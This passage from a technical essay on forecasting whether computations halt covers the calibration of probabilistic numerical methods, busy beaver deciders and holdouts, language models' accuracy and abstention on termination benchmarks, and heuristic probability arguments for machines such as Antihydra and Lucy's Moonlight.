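Bayesian quadrature starts with a prior over functions. We use Brownian motion, a random continuous path that starts at 0. Its change over any stretch of length w follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance w. Changes over stretches that don't overlap are independent. Before any evaluations, the area under the path between 0 and 1 has mean 0 and variance 1/3.

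Once we know the path's height at two neighboring points, its expected course between them is a straight line. The posterior mean of the area is therefore the trapezoid rule, which joins the known points with straight lines and adds up the area beneath them. Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026), in *Bayesian Quadrature*, trace this equivalence back to the 1970s. The path can still wander between the points, and a gap of width w adds w³/12 to the variance of the area. With n evaluations at 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, there are n gaps of width 1/n, so

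posterior variance = n × (1/n)³ / 12 = 1/(12n²).

For n = 2, the posterior mean is ½ × sin(0.25) + ¼ × sin(1) = 0.334, and the variance is 1/48. The true area is 0.310.

| Evaluations | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.577 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.334 | 0.144 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.316 | 0.072 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.310 | 0.003 | 0.000009 |

Doubling the number of evaluations halves the standard deviation but divides the error by about four. After 100 evaluations, the standard deviation is about 320 times the error. The method is underconfident here because sin(x²) is much smoother than a Brownian path.

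The model can just as easily be overconfident, because its variance depends only on where we evaluate the function, not on the values we find. For 1,000 × sin(x²), the error after four evaluations would be 5.7, but the standard deviation would still be 0.072. We can correct the variance's scale by fitting it by maximum likelihood to the observed jumps between neighboring points. For the original function, this lowers the standard deviation after 100 evaluations to about 0.0003, which is still 30 times the error.

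Hennig and colleagues show that a smoother prior can give better error bars. They integrated another smooth function with the trapezoid rule's jagged prior and with a smoother one, and the error bars from the smoother prior shrank at about the same rate as the actual error. When they integrated a function drawn from the jagged prior instead, the trapezoid rule's error bars were well calibrated and those from the smoother prior were far too narrow.

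The standard deviation can also be interpreted without probability. For this prior, Mahsereci and Karvonen's bound limits the error to the standard deviation times the square root of the integral of the squared slope. For sin(x²), that square root is 0.93, so the error after four evaluations can't exceed 0.067. Using this guaranteed bound requires a limit on the function's slope, which can't be obtained from the evaluations alone.

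### One problem cannot test calibration

A calibrated method that reports a standard deviation of 0.072 would sometimes have an error as small as 0.006 by luck, so this one result doesn't show that the standard deviation is too large. Cockayne, Ipsen and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Iterative Methods for Linear Systems*, compare judging a method on one problem to asking whether the number 3 is meaningfully related to a bell curve. We need to test the method on many problems, and have to decide where those problems come from.

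Cockayne, Graham and colleagues (2020), in *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated*, draw test problems from the method's own starting distribution. They run the method on each problem and find the true answer's percentile in the distribution it outputs. The method is strongly calibrated if, for every suitable numerical summary of the answer, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A 90 percent interval then contains the true value 90 percent of the time.

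A method can be strongly calibrated without learning anything from the data. One that ignores the data and returns its starting distribution is strongly calibrated, just as a forecaster who gives every program the base rate of halting is calibrated.

A method is weakly calibrated if random draws from its outputs, pooled over many problems, have the same distribution as the starting beliefs. Weak calibration is easier to test, but absurd methods can satisfy it. Suppose the true value has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and we measure it with an error of the same variance. After a measurement y, the correct posterior has mean y/2. A method that uses −y/2 instead is still weakly calibrated, because the starting distribution is symmetric.

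Cockayne and colleagues tested five probabilistic solvers for differential equations on a predator-prey model, using 100 random draws of the model's parameters. They checked each solver's forecasts of the two population sizes at the end of the simulated period. The tests never rejected weak calibration, but they clearly rejected strong calibration in every case except one solver's forecasts for one population. Some solvers were overconfident and others underconfident. Each solver ran with only one choice of settings, so other settings might do better.

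Passing such a test would still not guarantee calibration on the problems people actually solve, because a function such as sin(x²) is not a random draw from a Brownian motion. Mahsereci and Karvonen consider some mismatch between the prior and the real function inevitable in all but toy examples.

### Linear solvers and the cost of adapting

A linear system has the form Ax = b, where A is a known table of numbers, b is a known list and x is the list we want to find. A short proof shows that some solvers of these systems are strongly calibrated.

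The simplest example has one unknown. To solve 3x = 1, start with a guess and repeatedly replace x with

x + 0.2 × (1 − 3x).

This is Richardson's method. Each round multiplies the error by 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4. Applying the same rule to every value in a starting distribution multiplies its standard deviation by the same factor each round. The ratio of error to standard deviation never changes, so if the starting distribution is calibrated, so is every later one. Cockayne and colleagues proved this for a broad class of methods that repeat one fixed linear rule. The result holds even if the method diverges, since the standard deviation then grows along with the error.

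*Affine Tracing* (Hegde, Pförtner and Cockayne, 2026) extended the proof to rules that change from round to round. Each rule must multiply the current estimate by a matrix and add a fixed vector, and it must leave the exact solution unchanged.

The conjugate gradient method, a standard fast solver, falls outside this class because it uses b to choose its search directions. Adaptive choices don't necessarily harm calibration. In quadrature, we can use earlier values to pick the next point because we have already conditioned on those values. But BayesCG, the probabilistic version of conjugate gradients, treats its search directions as fixed in advance, even though they depend on b and therefore on the unknown x. Because BayesCG ignores this information, its distributions can be much too wide. *Statistical Properties of the Probabilistic Numeric Linear Solver BayesCG* (2022) calls such distributions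 pessimistic.

One earlier correction matched the total spread to the size of the error so closely that the squared error, measured in units of the spread, was the same for every problem. In a calibrated method, it would vary by chance. In *Randomised Postiterations for Calibrated BayesCG*, Vyas, Hegde and Cockayne (2025) restore this variation by running the solver for extra rounds and multiplying each extra correction by 1 + z, where z is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They prove that the result passes a calibration test based on this squared error. The proof assumes that the extra rounds continue until the solver finds the exact solution, but in practice the method runs only a few and treats any remaining error as zero. The method also deliberately gives up accuracy, since the same extra rounds without the noise would give a better estimate.

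Hegde and colleagues instead looked for calibrated methods that are also fast. They made a probabilistic version of multigrid, which speeds up a solver by working on coarse and fine grids in turn, and used it to estimate a global temperature map from 36,450 data points. Its error fell much faster than the error of a BayesCG version, although the two errors were similar by the end of the run.

The method in *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (Hou, Park and colleagues, 2025) doesn't rely on the prior being right. A small computer solves a stream of systems and uses occasional feedback from a more powerful one to adjust the size of its uncertainty sets, so that over the long run they contain the true solution as often as intended. For integrals, *Scalable Bayesian Quadrature via Operator-Adapted Features* (2026) proves that certain intervals contain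 the answer at least as often as intended once there are enough evaluations. But the theorem is for evaluations with random noise, which a computer evaluating sin(x²) doesn't have.

### Forecasting when a loop will stop

The residual is the amount by which an estimate fails to satisfy its equation. For 3x = 1, it is 1 − 3x. Suppose the loop starts at x = 0 and stops once the residual is smaller than 0.0001. In exact arithmetic, the residual after m rounds is 0.4^m. It is 0.000105 after 10 rounds and 0.000042 after 11, so the loop stops in round 11.

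Waiting usually lowers the credence that a computation will halt, but the early rounds of this calculation raise it, because the residual shrinks at a steady rate from one round to the next. If we can prove that the rate will continue, the credence in halting should be 1.

With many unknowns, the residual is a mixture of parts that shrink at different rates, and an early forecast can miss a slow one. Suppose the residual is

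0.4^m + 0.001 × 0.99^m.

The first few values look almost the same as before, so we would still predict round 11. But the slow part dominates after about seven rounds, and the loop runs until round 230. A forecaster who allows for slow parts should therefore give a wide range of stopping times, with most of the uncertainty toward later rounds.

### A loop that rounding error keeps running

Now suppose the computer rounds every result to three significant digits. Starting again from x = 0, the loop produces these values:

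| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.312 | 0.325 | 0.330 | 0.332 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Residual | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.064 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In round 8, the correction is 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002. Adding it to 0.333 gives 0.3332, which the computer rounds back to 0.333. The same thing happens in every later round, so the residual stays at 0.001 and the loop never stops.

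Through round 6, these residuals are nearly the same as in exact arithmetic. Anyone who extrapolated from them would confidently predict that the loop would stop in round 11. Knowing the precision would have prevented this mistake, because with three digits the residual near the solution is either exactly 0 or at least 0.001. The loop can therefore stop only if rounding makes the residual 0. If we start from x = 0.4, the loop does stop in round 5, when it reaches 0.334 and 3 × 0.334 = 1.002 rounds to 1.00.

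A residual that levels off near 0.001 could mean either that the loop is stuck or that part of the residual is still shrinking slowly. We can tell which by comparing the loop's complete states. This loop carries only x from one round to the next, so once x repeats, the loop must run forever. In the slow case, x is still changing.

More computation can even increase the error. Cockayne and colleagues, in *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods*, mention climate models run in low-precision arithmetic, where shorter time steps can increase the total error because they require more calculations, each of which is rounded. Suppose a step of length h gives an approximation error of h and a rounding error of 10^(−7)/h. The total is never below about 0.0006, so a program that keeps halving h until the total is below 0.0001 will never stop.

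Rounding can also make a loop stop too soon. With exact arithmetic, the conjugate gradient method solves a system with d unknowns within d rounds, but rounding removes that guarantee. The version that Vyas and colleagues give updates its residual from the previous one instead of recalculating it from x. The updated value can therefore fall below the tolerance while the true residual is still above it, so a forecast that the loop will stop doesn't imply that its answer will be accurate.

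### Programs with nothing to extrapolate

Forecasts like these need a quantity that approaches the stopping threshold in a regular way, and a program doesn't have to have one. For any program P, we can even build a loop whose residuals look regular but are useless for forecasting. The residual halves each round until it is about 0.001. After that, the loop runs one step of P per round and keeps the residual constant, setting it to 0 if P halts. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the loop stops if and only if P halts, but until then its residuals are the same for every P.

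The Goldbach program could output the number of ways to write each even number n as a sum of two primes, and it would halt if that number were ever 0. There are 2 ways for 10, 6 for 100, 28 for 1,000 and 127 for 10,000. These counts are rising away from 0, which suggests that the program will run forever. But no known rule limits how far the count can fall from one even number to the next, so turning the trend into a probability of halting requires assumptions about how the primes are distributed.

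## Updating on proof attempts by provers and language models

Only a proof could establish that the Goldbach program runs forever, and most attempts at such proofs fail. A failed attempt is also evidence, and how much it should change a credence depends on how often the same prover succeeds on similar programs.

### Two kinds of proof

To prove that a program halts, we look for a quantity that falls each time the program goes around its loop and can't fall forever. This program finds the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers, a and b:

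```
while b > 0:
    a, b = b, a mod b
print a
```

Here, a mod b is the remainder from dividing a by b. It is never negative and always smaller than b, so the second number falls every round and must eventually reach 0. The argument covers every pair of inputs, which running the program can't do.

To prove that a program never halts, we look for a set of states that includes the starting state, includes no stopping state, and has no way out. For this program, the odd numbers will do:

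```
n = 1
while n ≠ 10:
    n = n + 2
```

The program starts at an odd number, adding 2 to an odd number gives another odd number, and 10 isn't odd. The set of odd numbers includes some that the program never reaches, such as −3, but the argument still holds. A set that is larger than necessary is often easier to describe.

Every halting program has a quantity of the first kind, the number of steps it has left, and every program that runs forever has a set of the second kind, the states it visits. The difficulty is finding a quantity or set that we can check. If the Goldbach program runs forever, the states it visits form a suitable set, but showing that none of them is a stopping state amounts to proving Goldbach's conjecture.

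### How deciders find such sets

Deciders automate the search. According to *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025), each decider targets one type of endless behavior. The simplest look for loops, in which a machine returns to an earlier state with the same tape, or repeats the same moves while moving along the tape.

This three-state machine, which starts in state A on a blank tape, does neither:

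| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move left, go to B | write 1, move right, stay in A |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move left, stay in B |
| C | stop | write 1, move right, go to A |

The machine sweeps back and forth over a block of 1s, adding a 1 at each end. Every sweep is longer than the last, so a loop decider gives no answer. But the machine can stop only by reading a 0 in state C, and two facts rule this out:

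- In state B, the cell to the right of the head always holds a 1. The machine enters or stays in B only by writing a 1 and moving left.
- In state C, the head always reads a 1. The machine enters C only from B, by moving right onto that cell.

The most productive decider in the proof that BB(5) is 47,176,870 generalizes this argument. It records which patterns of a few cells can occur around the head. When the head moves and a new cell comes into view, the decider allows for anything there that fits the patterns recorded so far. It adds patterns until no new ones appear. If none of them leads to a stop instruction, the machine never halts. Like the odd numbers, the resulting set can include situations that never arise. If one of those leads to a stop instruction, the decider can't give an answer, even if the machine runs forever.

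Other deciders describe the tape differently. One compresses repeated blocks and treats any count above a limit as "many". Another uses a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and reads the tape once before accepting or rejecting it.

### From five states to six

Georgi Georgiev, who goes by Skelet, published a program in 2003 that left 43 five-state machines unsettled. The program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal, which other people could hardly check. The researchers who started again in 2022 required a verified proof for every machine. Aaronson reported that year in *Busy Beaver Updates* that they still had 1.5 million machines unsettled.

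Two years later, they had no undecided machines left. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the pattern-recording decider, an improved version of one of Georgiev's techniques, decided slightly more than 99.87 percent of the machines that don't fall into simple loops. Every decider failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. The proof for another, Skelet #17, takes almost 7,000 lines. The proof checker Coq verified the whole proof, including the list of machines and the correctness of the deciders. In 1990, Allen Brady, who had proved the value of BB(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove this value of BB(5).

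BusyBeaverWiki listed 1,303 six-state holdouts on October 30, 2026, or 608 counting equivalent machines as one. It also gives an informal count of 998, which apparently leaves out machines whose proofs nobody has formally verified yet.

Progress has sped up. In January, BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly report on busy beaver research, recorded a 0.9 percent drop in holdouts, from 1,326 to 1,314. The September edition of *TMBR* (2026) reports that the number of inequivalent holdouts fell from 964 on September 8 to 797 on September 30, and attributes much of the drop to AI solvers. The number fell another 24 percent in October. Some of the remaining machines may stay undecided for much longer, because their behavior depends on hard problems resembling the Collatz conjecture.

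### What a failed attempt is worth

Suppose our credence that a machine halts is h, and that a decider proves non-halting for a share d of the machines that never halt. The decider is never wrong, so it always fails on machines that halt. After it fails on ours,

credence = h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − d)).

With h = 0.5 and d = 0.9, the credence rises to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. The decider would have identified nine out of ten non-halting machines, so its failure is strong evidence for halting.

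But we have usually run the machine as well. If S(t) is the share of halting machines that would still be running by now,

credence = h × S(t) / (h × S(t) + (1 − h)(1 − d)).

If 95 percent of halting machines would have stopped by time t, S(t) is 0.05 and the credence in halting falls to 0.025/0.075, or 1/3. Running the machine to time t without a halt multiplies the odds of halting by 0.05, and the failed proof attempt multiplies them by 10.

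Roughly six million five-state machines remained after the first short runs and loop checks, and 183 of them halt, so the starting credence that any one of them halts is 0.00003. At its 99.87 percent success rate, the decider leaves roughly 8,000 of these machines unsettled, including the 183. Its failure on a machine therefore raises the credence that the machine halts to about 0.02, more than 700 times the starting value. Running all the unsettled machines for BB(5) steps then identifies the 183 that halt and lowers the credence for the rest to 0.

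### When the evidence overlaps

Multiplying the two factors doesn't require assuming independence. The decider fails on every halting machine, however long the machine runs, and a non-halting machine is still running whether or not the decider can prove that it never halts. In each group, one of the two observations was certain, so it can't be correlated with the other. However, the shares must come from the class the machine was drawn from.

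A long run and a failed proof attempt can overlap as evidence when the prover can also prove halting, as most software verifiers can. Suppose halting and non-halting are equally likely at the outset, 5 percent of halting programs are slow, and the prover succeeds on 80 percent of halting programs and 90 percent of non-halting ones. If its success is independent of runtime, 1 percent of halting programs are both slow and unproved, and the credence in halting after both observations is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 0.09. If it proves halting only for programs that finish quickly, the slow 5 percent all remain unproved and the credence is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.1), or 1/3, the same as if the prover had never tried to prove halting. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because programs that run for a long time tend to be complicated.

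The same problem arises when two deciders fail. If each independently settles 90 percent of non-halting machines, both fail on only 1 percent. With S(t) still at 0.05, the credence in halting rises from 1/3 to 0.83. If both settle the same 90 percent, it stays at 1/3.

Work on the six-state machines suggests that repeating a method adds very little evidence about whether a machine halts. BusyBeaverWiki reports that one contributor reran an existing prover with much larger limits and solved 11 of 2,728 holdouts, or 0.4 percent. If nearly all holdouts run forever, the prover's failure to solve a machine raises that machine's odds of halting by a factor of only 1.004. A new decider by mxdys settled 113 of 1,534 holdouts on its first run, so its failure raises the odds by a factor of 1.08, which is still small.

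Success rates measured on all machines overstate how much another failed proof attempt should change the probability that a holdout halts. Nick Drozd explains in a comment on Aaronson's post that holdouts behave in new or unusual ways by definition, since otherwise an earlier detector would have caught them. Some do halt, including a six-state machine that a contributor simulated to its halt on September 24, 2026.

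For some machines, every proof attempt within a given set of axioms must fail. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard foundation for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF can't prove it. Later versions need as few as 432 states, pending verification. A ZF-based prover's failure on such a machine is no evidence about whether the machine halts.

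### Language models as provers and guessers

A language model can guess whether a program halts even when it can't prove the answer. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026), Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested five models on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, the software verification competition. Of these programs, 65.6 percent terminate.

The question is whether a program terminates on every input. One of the benchmark's programs amounts to this loop, where x and y can be any whole numbers:

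```
while y > 0:
    if x < 0: y = −x − 1
    else: y = y − 1
```

If x is 0 or more, y counts down and the loop ends. If x is −1, y becomes 0 and the loop also ends. If x is −2 or less and y starts above 0, y is set to the same positive number in every round, and the loop runs forever. The correct verdict is "does not terminate", yet the program halts on about three-quarters of its inputs. A credence about a particular run therefore has to take the input into account.

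Sultan and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score. For terminating programs, this is the harmonic mean of the share of "terminates" verdicts that are correct and the share of terminating programs that receive that verdict. Always answering "terminates" would score 0.79 on terminating programs and 0 on non-terminating ones.

| Model | F1, terminating | F1, non-terminating | Competition score, one answer | Competition score, unanimous vote |
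|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.49 | −5,145 | 546 |

With the vote, the top two models would have placed second and third in the 2025 competition. The winning verifier, PROTON, scored 3,685 out of a possible 4,079.

A verdict of "does not terminate" must come with a witness, a graph of an execution path that leads into an endless cycle. A separate program then checks the witness. Only 41.4 percent of GPT-5's correct non-termination verdicts and 40.7 percent of Claude's had a witness that passed this check. These rates are lower bounds, because Sultan and colleagues used a single checker, while the competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers does. Still, very few of the failures were formatting errors.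 Most of the witnesses were well formed but described a path that the checker rejected.

Longer programs were harder for every model. The programs that GPT-5 wrongly called terminating averaged about 13,500 tokens, compared with 4,400 for those it correctly called terminating. It also failed on 15 percent of one group of multithreaded programs but on almost no programs built from ordinary loops, arrays or recursion. A forecaster who knows a program's length and type should therefore not use the model's overall accuracy as its reliability on that program.

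The unanimous vote takes ten answers from the same model and ignores any "unknown". If the rest agree, their answer is the verdict; otherwise the verdict is "unknown". GPT-5's answers conflicted on 3 percent of programs, Claude's on 8 percent and Qwen's on 23 percent. Sultan and colleagues read GPT-5's small gain from voting as a sign of better calibration, but it is more direct evidence of consistency, since a model can give the same wrong answer ten times. Nobody asked the models for probabilities, so the results can't show whether the models are calibrated.

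*CWM* includes an earlier test, HaltEval-prelim, with 115 terminating and 115 non-terminating Python programs that Llama-3-70B translated from C. CWM and Qwen3-32B both scored about 0.94 when allowed to reason first. When they had to answer immediately, they scored 0.37 and 0.49, while always answering "terminates" scores 0.5. A model that answered "does not terminate" had to name an input, and the test accepted the input if the program was still running after five seconds. The test therefore treats a censored run as an endless one, but only for programs already known not to terminate.

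According to the paper, real software may have hundreds or thousands of terminating loops for each endless one. This ratio strongly affects how far to trust a model's verdict. Suppose a model correctly classifies 94 percent of terminating programs and 94 percent of endless ones. A verdict of "does not terminate" then multiplies the odds of non-termination by 0.94/0.06, or about 16. If half of the programs are endless, the credence in non-termination rises from 0.5 to 0.94. If only one in 1,000 is endless, it rises from 0.001 to 0.015, and nearly all such verdicts are false alarms.

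Newer models have been used on harder programs. According to BusyBeaverWiki, a contributor known as prurq reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 and Aristotle, an AI prover, had settled 21 of the 60 remaining machines with two states and five symbols. Those machines had no existing proofs for the models to memorize. By contrast, a user in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) had Claude prove results about four-state machines but acknowledged that its training data included an existing proof.

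### How sure a verifier has to be

SV-COMP's scoring determines how confident a participant should be before answering. A correct "terminates" earns 2 points, a wrong one costs 32, and "unknown" scores 0. With a credence q that the program terminates, the expected score for answering "terminates" is

2q − 32(1 − q).

This is positive only if q is above 32/34, or about 0.94. One wrong answer cancels out 16 correct ones.

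A correct "does not terminate" earns 1 point if its witness is valid and 0 if it isn't, and a wrong one costs 16. Let p be the credence that the program doesn't terminate, and w the probability that the witness is valid if the verdict is correct. Answering is worthwhile if

pw − 16(1 − p) > 0, or p > 16/(16 + w).

| Answer | Credence needed in that answer |
|---|---|
| Terminates | 0.941 |
| Does not terminate, witness certain to be valid | 0.941 |
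| Does not terminate, witness valid 41 percent of the time | 0.975 |
| Does not terminate, no valid witness | never worthwhile |

A participant who can check the witness before answering has an easier decision. A valid witness proves that the program doesn't terminate, so answering "does not terminate" is safe. Without one, that answer scores zero at best and may lose 16 points, so "unknown" is better even for a participant with 0.99 credence that the program doesn't terminate.

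The prompt warned the models that wrong answers would lose points and recommended abstaining when unsure, but GPT-5 answered "unknown" only 0.5 percent of the time and Claude 0.3 percent. The vote raised both models' scores by replacing their inconsistent answers with "unknown", so those answers must have been losing points on balance, which means the models answered in many cases where their chance of being right was too low.

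### The Riemann program

In November 2026, a proof settled whether the search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis ever halts. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 744-state Turing machine for this search, and BusyBeaverWiki reports that Joseph Shunia presented one with 120 states in September.

Until then, the belief that these machines run forever rested on indirect evidence, such as the failure to find a counterexample. Mathematicians had also failed to find a proof for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The Metaculus forecasters who gave the hypothesis a 92 percent probability evidently didn't regard the lack of a proof as strong evidence against it.

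Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's mathematical library.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
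3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the library's statement.
4. Several proof checkers accepted the exported proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, also without errors.

The variety of checkers matters because their errors could overlap, just as the blind spots of deciders can. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year, and that researchers found several in Lean's. He therefore wrote a checker that is formally proven not to accept false proofs. It was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

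People now know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet have a complete proof they can read. Rubinstein's guide to the argument ran to 265 pages on November 22 and still relied on 13 statements that it didn't prove. People could update their credence that the search will halt without waiting for that explanation. They still need to check that any particular machine's table carries out the search, since a mistake there could make the machine halt even though the hypothesis is true. Lean has already verified the construction of the 25-state Goldbach machine.

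Mathematicians' failure to prove that the Goldbach program runs forever counts slightly in favor of halting. With a starting credence in halting of 0.4 and the logarithmic tail, the program's long run without halting lowers the credence to about 0.03. If mathematicians had a 30 percent chance of finding a proof by now, assuming the conjecture is true, their failure raises the credence to 0.05. If they had a 90 percent chance, it rises to 0.26. Specialists describe the problem as out of reach of current methods, which favors the 0.05 figure.

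As provers get stronger, a failed attempt to prove that a program runs forever will become more informative, because a stronger prover is more likely to find a proof if the program does run forever. This applies only after someone has seriously tried the stronger provers on that program, and failed attempts often go unpublished.

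## Heuristic arguments for programs that no proof has settled

Researchers understand some of the 1,303 unsettled six-state machines very well. BusyBeaverWiki lists about twenty machines and families of machines, nicknamed Cryptids, whose behavior can be described in a few lines of arithmetic, but nobody can prove whether they halt. We can estimate how likely one of these machines is to halt by treating part of its arithmetic as if it were random. This is called a heuristic argument.

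### Antihydra as a random walk

The best-known Cryptid is Antihydra, which mxdys reported in June 2024. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives a short program equivalent to the machine:

```
h = 8
c = 0
while c ≠ −1:
    if h is even: c = c + 2
    else: c = c − 1
    h = h + (half of h, rounded down)
halt
```

The number h grows by about half in each round. The counter c reaches −1 only if, at some point, odd numbers have come up more than twice as often as even ones.

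| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| c | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Chance of halting if parity is random | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

The last row assumes that each new number is even or odd with equal probability, like a coin toss. The counter then follows a random walk that goes up 2 or down 1, for an average gain of 1/2 per round. Let P(n) be the chance that it ever reaches −1 from n. The next round leads to n − 1 or n + 2, so

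P(n) = ½ P(n − 1) + ½ P(n + 2).

Trying P(n) = x^n gives x³ − 2x + 1 = 0, which factors into (x − 1)(x² + x − 1) = 0. We need P(−1) = 1, and P(n) must approach 0 as n grows. Only the root x = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, allows this, so

P(n) = ((√5 − 1)/2)^(n + 1).

Researchers have simulated 2^38 (about 275 billion) rounds, and the counter is now above 2^37. The formula gives a chance of halting below 10^(−28,000,000,000). Even if every later number were odd, the counter would need another 137 billion rounds to reach −1.

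The coin model is exactly right about the first k rounds if the starting value of h is drawn at random from 0 to 2^k − 1. The last k binary digits of h determine whether each of the first k numbers is even or odd, and different digits give different patterns, so every possible pattern appears exactly once in this range. Some starting values lead to a halt. From 6, the numbers are 6, 9, 13 and 19, and the counter reaches −1 in the fourth round. But Antihydra always starts from 8, and nobody has proved that 8 behaves like a typical starting value.

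### A fixed chance that keeps coming back

Lucy's Moonlight is a six-state machine that a contributor known as Racheline found in March 2025. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Lucy's Moonlight*, it runs in stages, each with a countdown that drops by 1 whenever a second, growing number is divisible by 3 and drops by 2 whenever it isn't. The machine halts if the countdown lands on 1 when the second number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Otherwise, it starts another stage, usually with a far longer countdown. The first two countdowns start at 14 and 11,292, and the third starts at a number with 2,902 digits.

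If the remainders are random, the countdown falls by 5/3 on average, so it lands on 1 about three-fifths of the time. A third of those landings halt the machine, so the chance of halting is about 1/5 per stage. The chance of running for k stages without halting is 0.8^k, which tends to 0, so the probability of eventually halting is 1 under this model.

Antihydra's chances of halting in each remaining round add up to almost zero, because its counter keeps climbing away from −1. Lucy's Moonlight, however, has a constant chance of halting in every stage, so running through many stages without halting doesn't make it any less likely to halt eventually.

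Racheline also found a machine that could either halt or run forever, described in BusyBeaverWiki's *1RB1LE_0LC0LB_1RD1LC_1RD1RA_1RF0LA_---1RE*. Its countdown falls by 3 or 2, depending on whether a second number is even or odd. If parity is random, a long countdown ends on 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. From 2, the machine halts half the time. From 0 or 1, half the time it enters a pattern that repeats forever as it moves along the tape. In all other cases, it starts another stage. Each stage therefore has a 0.2 chance of halting, a 0.3 chance of entering the repeating pattern and a 0.5 chance of leading to another stage. The chance of eventually halting is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 2/5, which agrees with Racheline's estimate.

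This machine has already started over four times, which had about a 1 in 16 chance of happening. Racheline found it "crazy" that machines like this one weren't halting in reasonable amounts of time. Selection explains at least part of this, because simulation removes the machines that halt early from the list. The five-state champion was even luckier. Brubaker's *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* describes it as a loop that halts when a certain number leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3. It passes 14 such checks, which would happen by chance about once in 290 tries, and halts at the fifteenth. We know about this machine because it ran longer than millions of others, so its luck is no evidence against the random model.

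### Conway's word for it

Busy beaver researchers call Antihydra "probviously" non-halting and Lucy's Moonlight "probviously" halting. Conway coined the word, short for "probabilistically obvious", in *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems* (2013) for a rule that sends 2k to 3k, 4k + 1 to 3k + 1, and 4k − 1 to 3k − 1. Starting from 8, the rule gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45 and so on. A program that applies the rule until 8 comes up again halts if and only if the sequence is a cycle.

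Each move multiplies the number n by about 3/2 or 3/4, depending on whether n is even or odd. If even and odd numbers are equally likely, n roughly doubles every twelve moves. Conway followed the sequence for 200,000 moves, by which time it had passed 10^5,000. Each move multiplies 1/n by about 2/3 or 4/3, which average to 1, so under the same assumption, the chance that n ever falls by a factor of F is at most about 1/F. The chance of getting back to 8 from 10^5,000 is therefore below about 10^(−4,999).

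Starting from 82, the sequence at one point falls by a factor of more than 75,989 over 227 moves, where Conway expected it to grow by a factor of almost 2^19. He thought this cast "some doubt" on such arguments, but a fall this large isn't surprising under the coin model. The chance of one from any given point is up to about 1 in 76,000, and Conway's plot covers 120,000 forward moves (six sequences of 20,000 each).

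Conway also thought that nobody would ever prove that 8 doesn't come up again, because there may be no reason for it except that a return is unlikely. He consoled disappointed readers by suggesting that errors in published proofs are far more common than such coincidences.

### The allowance for a wrong model

Conway's comparison leaves out the chance that the random model itself is wrong. The figure of 10^(−28,000,000,000) for Antihydra leaves it out too, so no one should use that figure as their credence that the machine halts.

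Let w be the probability that the parities have some hidden structure that the coin model misses, and r the probability that Antihydra halts if they do. Then

credence = (1 − w) × (chance under the coin model) + w × r.

With w = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the credence is 0.001. The first term is so small that changing it to 10^(−50) would make no practical difference.

Simulating twice as many rounds would roughly square the coin model's chance of halting, but it would barely change the credence that Antihydra halts unless it also provided evidence about hidden structure. Suppose half of the structures that could make Antihydra halt would show up in those extra rounds. If none did, the credence would fall to about 0.0005.

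The same allowance for hidden structure applies to machines that probviously halt. If there is a 1 percent chance that such structure prevents Lucy's Moonlight from ever reaching its halting instruction, the credence that it halts is 0.99, even though the random model gives a probability of 1.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) make the same distinction in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. They say a heuristic probability covers only "chance", meaning how the outcome would vary if the model were right, and not the possibility that somebody will find a correlation that changes the whole estimate.

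### What the parities show so far

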